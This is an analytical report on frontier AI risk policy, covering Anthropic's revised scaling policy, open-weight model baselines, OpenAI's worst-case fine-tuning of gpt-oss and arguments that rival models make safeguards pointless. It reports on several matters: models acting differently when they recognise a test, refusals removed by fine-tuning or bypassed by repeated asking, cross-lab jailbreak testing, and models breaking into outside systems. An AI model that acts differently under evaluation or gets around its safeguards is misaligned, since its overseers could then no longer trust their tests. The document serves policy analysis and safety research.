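The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Protecting model weights against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause.

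*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains how this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards and would lower it only if competitors fell short. Now it starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. So if Anthropic knows nothing about its competitors, the more modest standard now applies instead of the stricter one.

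### What Anthropic's current policy promises

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, sets out three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic will do. Two involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one associated with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research.

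| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it can do so |
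| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the last two situations, comparison with competitors raises Anthropic's standard. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A company that follows this principle compares itself with good practice, so a careless rival doesn't make its standard easier to meet.

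The promises to delay don't cover a situation that could easily arise in a close race, where several companies have highly capable models and at least one of them can't show that its model is safe. Anthropic would then have no lead, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from its promise to delay until it has caught up with the careful ones. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that is a statement of intent rather than a promise.

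Uncertainty about rivals also affects Anthropic's promise differently from OpenAI's rule. If OpenAI can't find out how well a rival protects its model, it can't rigorously confirm what its rule requires, so its safeguards should stay where they are. If Anthropic can't find out, it lacks the strong evidence that would trigger its promise to delay. Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information and have to use its judgement.

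Karnofsky sees these promises as a way of signalling intentions and expects both their benefits and their downsides to be small. He would not want Anthropic to promise to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its competitors, because it could then be bound to a step that had major downsides and that nobody thought was a good idea. But he thinks the promises could help if all the relevant companies took a similar approach and showed each other their evidence.

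The policy has separate rules for arguing that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other AI systems. If the company determines that industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its risk report has to cover four further subjects:

- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
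- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on the policy. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

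Anthropic's rules make the argument more visible and involve more people in the decision. OpenAI's rule has no special approval step and doesn't require an account of lobbying. But Anthropic doesn't have to show that its release leaves total risk unchanged, or that it is more protective than the rival it cites. Its board could approve a release that adds to an already high risk if it accepted the company's account of the benefits.

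Anthropic does not seem to have reached this point. In February 2026 Karnofsky did not think catastrophic risk from existing AI systems was high, and in August the company still rated the risks from misalignment and biological weapons as low.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, one where no party can achieve alone what all could achieve together. The argument has three premises. Total risk depends on what every developer does. If one careful developer paused alone, the others would carry on, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A careful developer at the frontier also does good that the world would lose if that developer fell behind. Anthropic concludes that it can't commit unilaterally to the industry-wide standard. It says the situation it fears has not yet arisen but looks likely enough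 to prepare for.

Total risk depends on every developer, but any one developer's share isn't necessarily small. Suppose three companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one company pauses and the others change nothing, the total falls to about 4%. Even a short delay helps if the company uses it to make its own work safer. Cutting its chance from 2% to 1.5% lowers the total to about 5.4%. A full pause would do more harm than good only if it raised the risk from each of the other two companies from 2% to about 3%.

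Karnofsky expects bad effects of this kind if one company pauses alone. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see the pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit. He also doubts a pause would work as a warning. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that the risk of biological misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects AI companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where they can't show that their models are safe and can't convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused then would look alarmist, and that people might take its later warnings less seriously.

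He adds that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. If Anthropic fell behind, its calls for regulation might sound like an attempt to hold back competitors it could no longer beat.

Williams and Freund see more value in a pause as a signal. They think it would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have pushed others to deal with the collective action problem. They don't think a report that called the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would get the same reaction. Both sides are predicting how governments and rivals would respond, and that response probably depends on the evidence the company could show at the time. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause may one day be the right choice, but he objects to promising one in advance because he doesn't think anyone can specify the right conditions.

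Karnofsky also disagrees with the policy that the problem is one of collective action. He doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. He thinks some AI companies would race even if everyone else stopped.

If the companies preferred joint restraint, conditional promises would be a natural remedy, since each could agree to hold back as long as the others did. But such promises would achieve little if some companies would race regardless, and only regulation could then hold everyone to the same standard. Karnofsky's low expectations for Anthropic's promises about competitors are consistent with his view of the race. They also make Anthropic's political work more important, because regulation is the main way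 left to reach an industry-wide standard.

There is some evidence that a careful developer at the frontier does good. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, that some companies have built comparable filters against biological misuse, and that the ideas helped inform laws in California, New York and the EU. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models are harder to misuse than they would have been without its policy, although he is unsure whether this was worth the effort.

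But those achievements date from the years when Anthropic still had the stricter policy. They are good evidence that a frontier company can influence others by accepting demanding requirements, and weaker evidence that it will have the same influence without them. Karnofsky answers that the old policy worked mostly because everyone in the company knew that leadership had publicly committed to certain goals. He thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews can still provide much of the pressure, and that staff will work harder towards goals they can reach. He admits this is an open question.

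The premise also requires Anthropic to judge its own usefulness, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and they can't all be right. There is reason to check Anthropic's claim to be more careful, because its biological filters were off for months on its feedback platforms and its models broke into systems at outside companies.

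### The case for and against the rewrite

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They largely accept the collective-action argument. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they point out that the 2024 footnote made all its commitments conditional. They think the company had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind if it ever had to pause. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would give it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which they think was best.

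Karnofsky felt a related pressure inside Anthropic. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protections that he thought the company could put in place only by pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls.

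This is a serious problem for any policy that attaches severe consequences to a test result. Dropping the consequences makes it easier for the company to report a bad result honestly, but less happens when it does. Williams and Freund still think that ending the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps government intervention.

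Critics also argue that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may now weaken them too, without adding anything in return. They say some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe that its promise to pause was binding. They also object that the new reports depend largely on the company's own account, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. They argue that if Anthropic thinks collective action is the problem, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

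They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made alone without much expense or delay, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for any release above a certain capability level. Neither would require it to stop while others continued, so the collective-action argument is no reason to avoid them. That argument applies best to measures that are extremely expensive or slow the company down a lot, such as protecting model weights against the most capable states, and is much weaker for safeguards a company can easily keep whatever its rivals do.

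In the rewrite's favour, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Its risk reports cover both internal and public models and explain why the company decided to go ahead. No other frontier company did this in a structured way when Williams and Freund wrote their review. They also welcome Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards, and hope other companies will copy it.

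## Comparing a new model with the best open-weight models

Anyone can test an open-weight model, and attackers who download one can keep it indefinitely. A rival's closed model is a less reliable baseline because the developer has to guess how well the rival protects it, and the rival can change or withdraw it at any time. The open-weight baseline still misleads if the developer compares the wrong versions, and it rises whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model.

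### What changes when anyone can download a model

OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. Users came to download it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot take those copies back.

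The person running an open-weight model can switch off any filters that come with it. Refusals are part of the model itself, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the job laborious. Fine-tuning isn't always necessary. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by asking a few more times. The developer of an open-weight model also can't see who is misusing it or ban them.

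The same openness lets outsiders check a comparison. Z.ai published no cybersecurity benchmark results for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it released in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own tests and found the model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports the same match on short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 was closer to the older Opus 4.5. Outsiders can test closed models too, but usually only through the company's service, with its filters on unless the company agrees to remove them.

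### Three uses of the baseline

A developer planning an open release can compare its model with existing open-weight models or with closed ones, and the developer of a closed model can compare it with open-weight ones. In all three cases, the risk of misuse depends on how much help an attacker can get from each model, which may be far less than the model could give.

Suppose a test measures how much a model helps with a dangerous task, on a scale from 0 to 100. A new open-weight model scores 65 after an attacker fine-tunes it to cooperate, and the best existing open-weight model scores 50 after the same fine-tuning. The best closed model scores 70 when its developer switches off the filters, but only 30 when a persistent attacker uses it through the public service.

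| Existing model | Score | Lead of the new open-weight model (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, filters off | 70 | −5 |
| Best open-weight model, fine-tuned | 50 | +15 |
| Closed model, filters on | 30 | +35 |

Attackers can't use the closed model with its filters off, so the best they could get before the release was a score of 50, from the existing open-weight model. The release gives them 15 points more. A developer that compares raw capabilities will see that its model scores 5 points below the closed model and wrongly conclude that the release adds nothing. Ignoring a closed model's filters therefore understates the risk that an open release adds. The closed model's full capability is a fair baseline only if attackers can reliably get past its safeguards.

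Now suppose a company releases a closed model that scores 90 with its filters off and 40 with them on. An attacker who already has the open-weight model, which scores 50, gains nothing from the new service, but a thief who steals the new model's weights gains 40 points. The public service adds no capability only because of the filters, so the company can't use that result as a reason to weaken them.

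The strongest open-weight model overall may not be the strongest at the dangerous task. Some developers remove hazardous material from their training data, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The right baseline for biological misuse is therefore the open-weight model that is best at the relevant biology, even if its other abilities are mediocre.

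### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which shows little about what an attacker could do with the weights. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied how dangerous a capable attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, and could fine-tune the model but not build an equally good one from scratch.

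OpenAI made three kinds of fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. The first refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI gave the second extra training in biology and in using a web browser, and trained the third on puzzles from hacking competitions. It did not release any of these versions.

Wallace and colleagues used DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as open-weight baselines. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see what web browsing might add to an open-weight model. Their closed baseline was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its High capability level in both biology and cybersecurity. They used a version of o3 without refusals for biology, but kept the ordinary version for hacking because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

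The table shows how the biology version did.

| Test | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | About level with Kimi K2 | 1 point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Level with all three, within the margin of error | Worse |
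| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Significantly better | Worse |
| Four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About level |

On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of 20%, so testing only the released model would have missed this ability. The fine-tuned version fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, where the expert baseline was 54%. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, though this figure is probably for a different version of gpt-oss. The best open and closed models on that test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate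 of expert performance.

Fine-tuning made much less difference to hacking. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the tests. In simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Other ways of improving gpt-oss's performance added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That might suit an attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, which are problems that have little to do with hacking.

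OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but did not substantially advance them. This conclusion was one reason it released the model.

### Which way the study's choices bias the result

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models for misuse, because they lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all. They therefore compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to approximate its worst case with rivals that an attacker could have made more dangerous. Suppose a rival scores 55 as released and would score 62 after fine-tuning, while gpt-oss scores 60 after fine-tuning. The measured lead for gpt-oss is 5 points, but an attacker willing to fine-tune either model would do better with the rival.

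OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but tested its rivals' models as released. This exaggerates the risk that gpt-oss adds beyond existing open-weight models, so it works against OpenAI's conclusion that the increase was small. The reverse would have been much more worrying. But gpt-oss did significantly better than the rivals on the troubleshooting test even before its extra training. That is probably the best evidence of a real increase in the capability available to download, although the test had only 52 questions and other differences in set-up may have helped gpt-oss.

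Other choices could make the added risk look smaller than it was. The biology comparison used o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what attackers might get by tricking the public version or splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. If real attackers got less than that from o3, gpt-oss added more than the comparison suggests. OpenAI may also not have brought out everything gpt-oss could do, since its training sets were fairly small and its tools were simple. Wallace and colleagues considered only test scores, and acknowledged that models may also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run.

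The comparison with o3 is more useful as a check on absolute risk. Since o3 is below the High level, a fine-tuned gpt-oss that is no better than o3 is probably below it too. The claim that gpt-oss added little beyond other open-weight models looks reasonably sound, and a later index of general ability by the research group Epoch AI is consistent with it. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 142.2 and the July 2025 version of Qwen3 Thinking scored 145.8. The margins of error overlap, and the index does not measure skill in biology.

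### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after. Raschka counts only public closed models, so the lag behind companies' best internal models may be longer.

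Other estimates of the lag in general ability are close to this. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla, which promotes open source, gives an estimate of about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The lag in hacking appears to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten on those with private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models prepare more for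 the public tests, in which case public scores make the baseline look higher than it is.

Because the lag is so short, a baseline can be out of date before the release it is meant to justify. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out before gpt-oss but after SecureBio had finished its tests for OpenAI, so neither was in that comparison. A developer should state the date of its baseline and check again for newer models just before release.

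The lag also means that a closed model's marginal risk can shrink even if the model doesn't change. A model well ahead of every open-weight model in September may be level with one by December. The closed model is as dangerous as before, but attackers can now use the open-weight one instead. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare before the abilities of today's best closed models become available without the same safeguards.

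A lag in months doesn't show how much two models differ in danger. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made jumps in hacking ability that were among the biggest AISI had recorded. A four-month lag that spans such a jump means a much larger gap in ability than a four-month lag during slow progress. AISI warned that its lag estimate, which compares open-weight models with closed models released up to February, does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. For a decision about one model, a direct comparison on the dangerous task is more informative than an average lag.

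Downloadable models have certainly become more dangerous since the gpt-oss study. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks on a company network, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3. The model used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

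### Security rules that depend on open-weight models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, lets companies show how they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their most advanced models against theft and unauthorised access or release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. Otherwise, the duty lasts until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

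The open-weight baseline is particularly well suited to judging the risk of weight theft, because safeguards can be stripped from a stolen model just as they can from a downloaded open-weight one. If the stolen model is worse at everything, the thief has gained little that wasn't already freely available. The exemption covers only security, so a signatory still has to assess the exempt model's risks, put appropriate safeguards on its use and report on it.

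The word "inferior" is a problem because the exemption doesn't require the closed model to be worse at each dangerous task. Claude Fable 5 became publicly available in June 2026, and by December it scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the general index that Raschka used. If a lower score on that index were enough for the exemption, the Code would let a company with a model like Fable 5 stop protecting its weights. But if open-weight models are still six or seven months behind in hacking, Fable 5 might be more useful to a hacker than any model available for download. A safer reading would exempt a model only if open-weight models beat it at every task that could cause severe harm.

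Google DeepMind's policy lets the company adjust its security levels for any model that is not "meaningfully different" from public models with weaker security. This is looser than the EU exemption, because a model slightly better than the public one could qualify, whereas even an equal one does not qualify under the EU exemption. However, the EU Code removes the whole security commitment for exempt models, while Google DeepMind's policy permits only an adjustment.

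The two rules also differ in which models can serve as the baseline. "Public models with weaker security" could include a closed model that the public can use only through a company's service. A thief can't download that model and would have to steal it too. Weak security makes that easier, but until someone succeeds, stealing Google DeepMind's model would still give the thief something new. The allowance is much easier to defend if the public model is open-weight.

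### The case for this baseline

The best argument for an open-weight baseline is that it describes what attackers can obtain. A developer that uses a competitor's closed model as the baseline has to assume that the model will stay on sale and that its filters will stay weak. An open-weight baseline requires neither assumption. It may rise, but nobody can lower it by withdrawing a product, and outsiders can repeat the comparison later on the same model.

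The comparison also helps developers and regulators put their effort where it can still make a difference. Protecting a closed model's weights against a determined thief is expensive, and it achieves little if the thief could download an equally capable model for free. The company would do more good by spending the money to protect a model that is more capable than any open-weight one.

These arguments apply mainly to misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. A comparison with open-weight models is also little help in assessing that risk in a new model, because the new model could escape human control regardless of which models attackers can already download.

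### The case against it

Anyone may download the largest open-weight models, but running them takes expensive hardware and technical skill, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to be the main ones who misuse them. They add that a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users could then run. Even if such a model exists, attackers would not necessarily switch to it.

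Comparing only capabilities can also miss the effect of price. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. V4-Pro added little capability, but it would let an attacker with $1,000 pay for more than 3,500 such tasks instead of 80, with no company watching for abuse.

The most serious objection is that one developer's release raises the baseline for everyone. If a careless company publishes a dangerous model, every other company can cite that model to argue that its own adds little risk, and the EU exemption from security measures immediately covers more closed models. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that total risk could grow exponentially if developers keep judging new models against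 those already released. They see some value in comparing a new model with others on the market, but reject a policy in which each open release only has to be close to the previous one. They call this a "slippery slope" because nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the total risk proves too high.

Raman and colleagues propose setting limits on dangerous capability with a margin of safety, for example halfway to the level of a human expert for models intended for open release. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above the expert baseline on long answers about biological threats, so it would have exceeded such a limit on that test. But three rival models that were already available scored about the same, so withholding gpt-oss would not have taken that ability away from anyone. A fixed limit works much better if developers apply it before any model crosses it, and later developers may see it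 as pointless once one has.

Tse and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. They would compare an open release with what already exists, but also treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, since its developer can't monitor users or fix mistakes. They ask developers to test, as OpenAI did, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it. They also want developers to review periodically whether growth in capabilities across releases has changed what is acceptable.

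One weakness of their framework is that part of it compares raw capabilities. A release well below the closed frontier gets lighter testing, even though it could be the most dangerous model that attackers have ever been able to download. Also comparing each release with the best existing open-weight model would identify such models.

A developer can publish a model's weights after a delay, rather than at once or never. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. According to Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, selected security partners tested the model first, a wider group then got access, and the weights came last. A staged release gives the developer time to find out whether its comparison with the best open-weight models was wrong. This matters more for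 open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer that delays can still publish the weights later, but it can't recall them once they are public.

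## The argument that a similar model already available makes a new release harmless

A company that compares its model with a rival's often wants to draw a practical conclusion. If people can already get a similar model elsewhere, it may reason, then its own release does no harm and strict safeguards on it do little good. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that rely partly on this reasoning, and Anthropic did too until February 2026. The argument runs as follows:

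1. A rival's model has the same dangerous capability.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker.
3. Anyone the company's model refuses can use the rival's instead.
4. So weaker safeguards on the company's model add almost no harm.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that all the harm comes from people who want to cause it and would look for another model if one refused them. This is roughly true of terrorism and fraud, but not of bad medical advice or a model that escapes human control.

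### Judging a rival's model from outside

Checking a model properly requires access that a competitor normally doesn't have. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot study of sabotage, for example, it received the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, got written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

A company that tests a rival's model through the public service sees only what its own prompts and tools can get out of it. Someone who knows the model better may get more, so the result is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Equal scores also don't prove equal capability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes benchmarks as imperfect measures because one score may reflect several abilities at once. Two models could get the same score on a biology test, one through better factual recall and the other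 through better experiment planning, and only one might be of much use to an attacker.

Tests of safeguards are also hard to interpret. When a model refuses a request, testers can't easily tell whether the refusal came from its training or from a separate filter. Even if it answers, they don't know whether the rival company has logged the request and will close the account the next day. Williams and colleagues add that companies may be biased towards overrating their own safeguards and underrating their competitors'.

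### What cross-company testing can show

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models, and found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's results were different. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust model in those tests, but that o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more often.

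o4-mini looked safer than Claude in one company's tests and less safe in the other's. A company could have picked a test from either set of results to argue that its rival had weaker safeguards.

The exercise produced real evidence about the second premise. If a model gives detailed instructions for a weapon in a simulated request, its trained refusals have a gap, and its developer can't dismiss the finding as a rumour. But both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. A filter on the public service might have blocked the same answer from reaching a misuser, so the tests could make a rival's product look less safe than it was.

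Other features of the tests had the opposite effect. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its human testers had designed to break particular models, mostly OpenAI's own. The Claude models did very well, which OpenAI said it expected for that reason. Attacks designed for Claude might have worked better. Scoring and settings also affected the results. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. In another, they did better with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

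OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions and said it was not aiming for exact comparisons. The tests explored how the models tended to behave in deliberately difficult situations, and OpenAI did not try to estimate how likely that behaviour was in real use. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the first premise, that two models are equally useful for a particular attack. The results also went out of date quickly, since OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published them.

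Test recognition is also a problem here. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on Anthropic's test report for that model, Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly. A competitor with ordinary paid API access can't run that check because it requires access to the model's internals.

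Such testing also needs the rival's permission. According to Briefly's summary of the Techzine article, the relaxed access in 2025 was temporary, and Anthropic withdrew it soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies called unrelated. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two had come close to a new agreement. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, describes a legally binding deal under which each company would have tested the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Even if it had gone ahead, the deal would not have helped OpenAI assess an unreleased rival model, which OpenAI's rule on relaxing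 safeguards also covers.

An outside evaluator with full access to both models could compare them with safeguards on and off, and neither company would need to reveal its secrets to the other. Both companies are expanding their work with outside evaluators, although *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

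### Whether refused users would go elsewhere

Even if good testing has established the facts about the rival's model, the argument still depends on substitution, meaning that a misuser denied one model will use another that works as well. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for substitution to leave the total risk of misuse unchanged: misusers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

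Misusers may not know that a similar model is available. Someone planning an attack may start with the most famous chatbot, which isn't necessarily the most dangerous, and information about what other models can do may not be public. If the famous chatbot refuses, that person may conclude that AI can't help and give up. A market leader that drops its safeguards may therefore help people who would never have found the obscure alternative. The argument is stronger when a little-known company cites a famous rival, because misusers are more likely to know about the rival already.

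OpenAI's rule requires a public announcement, which lets outsiders check the company's reasoning. But people who want to misuse AI could also learn from it which model to try.

Williams and colleagues think switching models probably takes little effort in most cases, but not in all. Someone refused by one chatbot can open another in a minute. But moving from a commercial service to an open-weight model may mean renting hardware and learning to run the model, and some misusers will already have built their tools around the company's model. A week of extra work might stop a bored teenager, but a professional criminal group would put up with it.

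In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that AI did not consistently give more help to skilled attackers or to unskilled ones. A company therefore can't assume that the misusers it discourages are the people AI helps least, or that they were harmless anyway.

Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that misusers would gain nothing from using both models, since different models can have complementary strengths.

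Safeguards can also help when a misuser switches to another model. A company that monitors its service may notice a dangerous request, close the account and warn the authorities. If it stops monitoring because a rival doesn't monitor either, nobody sees the request.

### How much harm the safeguards still prevent

An invented example shows what happens when only some misusers switch to a rival's model. Suppose 100 people want to use a company's model for an attack, and a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. If the company's model refuses them, 70 will switch and 30 will not. Each person makes one attempt, which has a 2% chance of success with an unguarded model and a 0.5% chance without one.

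With the company's safeguards on, the expected number of successful attacks is 70 × 2% + 30 × 0.5%, or 1.55. With them off, all 100 people get help and the expected number is 2. Dropping the safeguards therefore adds 0.45 expected successful attacks, all from the 30 people who would not have switched, each of whom becomes 1.5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

Without the rival's model, dropping the safeguards would have added 1.5 successes. The rival's model has therefore removed 70% of the safeguards' value, leaving 30%. In general, dropping the safeguards increases successes by N(1 − s)(p₁ − p₀), where N is the number of misusers, s is the share who would switch to the rival's model, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with and without an unguarded model. As long as an unguarded model helps at all, the increase is zero only if everyone would switch.

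The next table changes one assumption at a time. The company's safeguards stop everyone when they are on, and all the misusers choose the company's model when the safeguards are off.

| Situation | Expected successes, safeguards on | Expected successes, safeguards off | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 would switch | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 70 would switch | 1.55 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 70 would switch, but dropping the safeguards attracts 10 more misusers | 1.55 | 2.2 | 0.65 |
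| 70 would switch, but the rival's safeguards stop half of them | 1.025 | 2 | 0.975 |
| 70 would switch, but the rival's model gives only a 1.2% chance of success | 0.99 | 2 | 1.01 |
| No rival model exists | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Mistakes about the rival's model can matter more than mistakes about who would switch. If the rival's model gives a 1.2% chance of success instead of the 2% the company assumes, the added harm more than doubles, from 0.45 to 1.01. Misjudging the rival's safeguards has almost as large an effect.

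The calculation can also overstate what safeguards achieve, because in practice they don't stop everyone. If 6 of the 30 people who wouldn't switch could get past the company's safeguards, removing the safeguards would affect only the other 24 and add 0.36 successes.

Whether 0.45 extra successes is "almost no harm" depends on how much harm each success does. The expected loss is $900 if each success is a fraud that costs its victim $2,000, but the expected toll is 450 deaths if each success kills 1,000 people. A company that reports only the share of misusers who would switch leaves out the most important figure, the harm per success.

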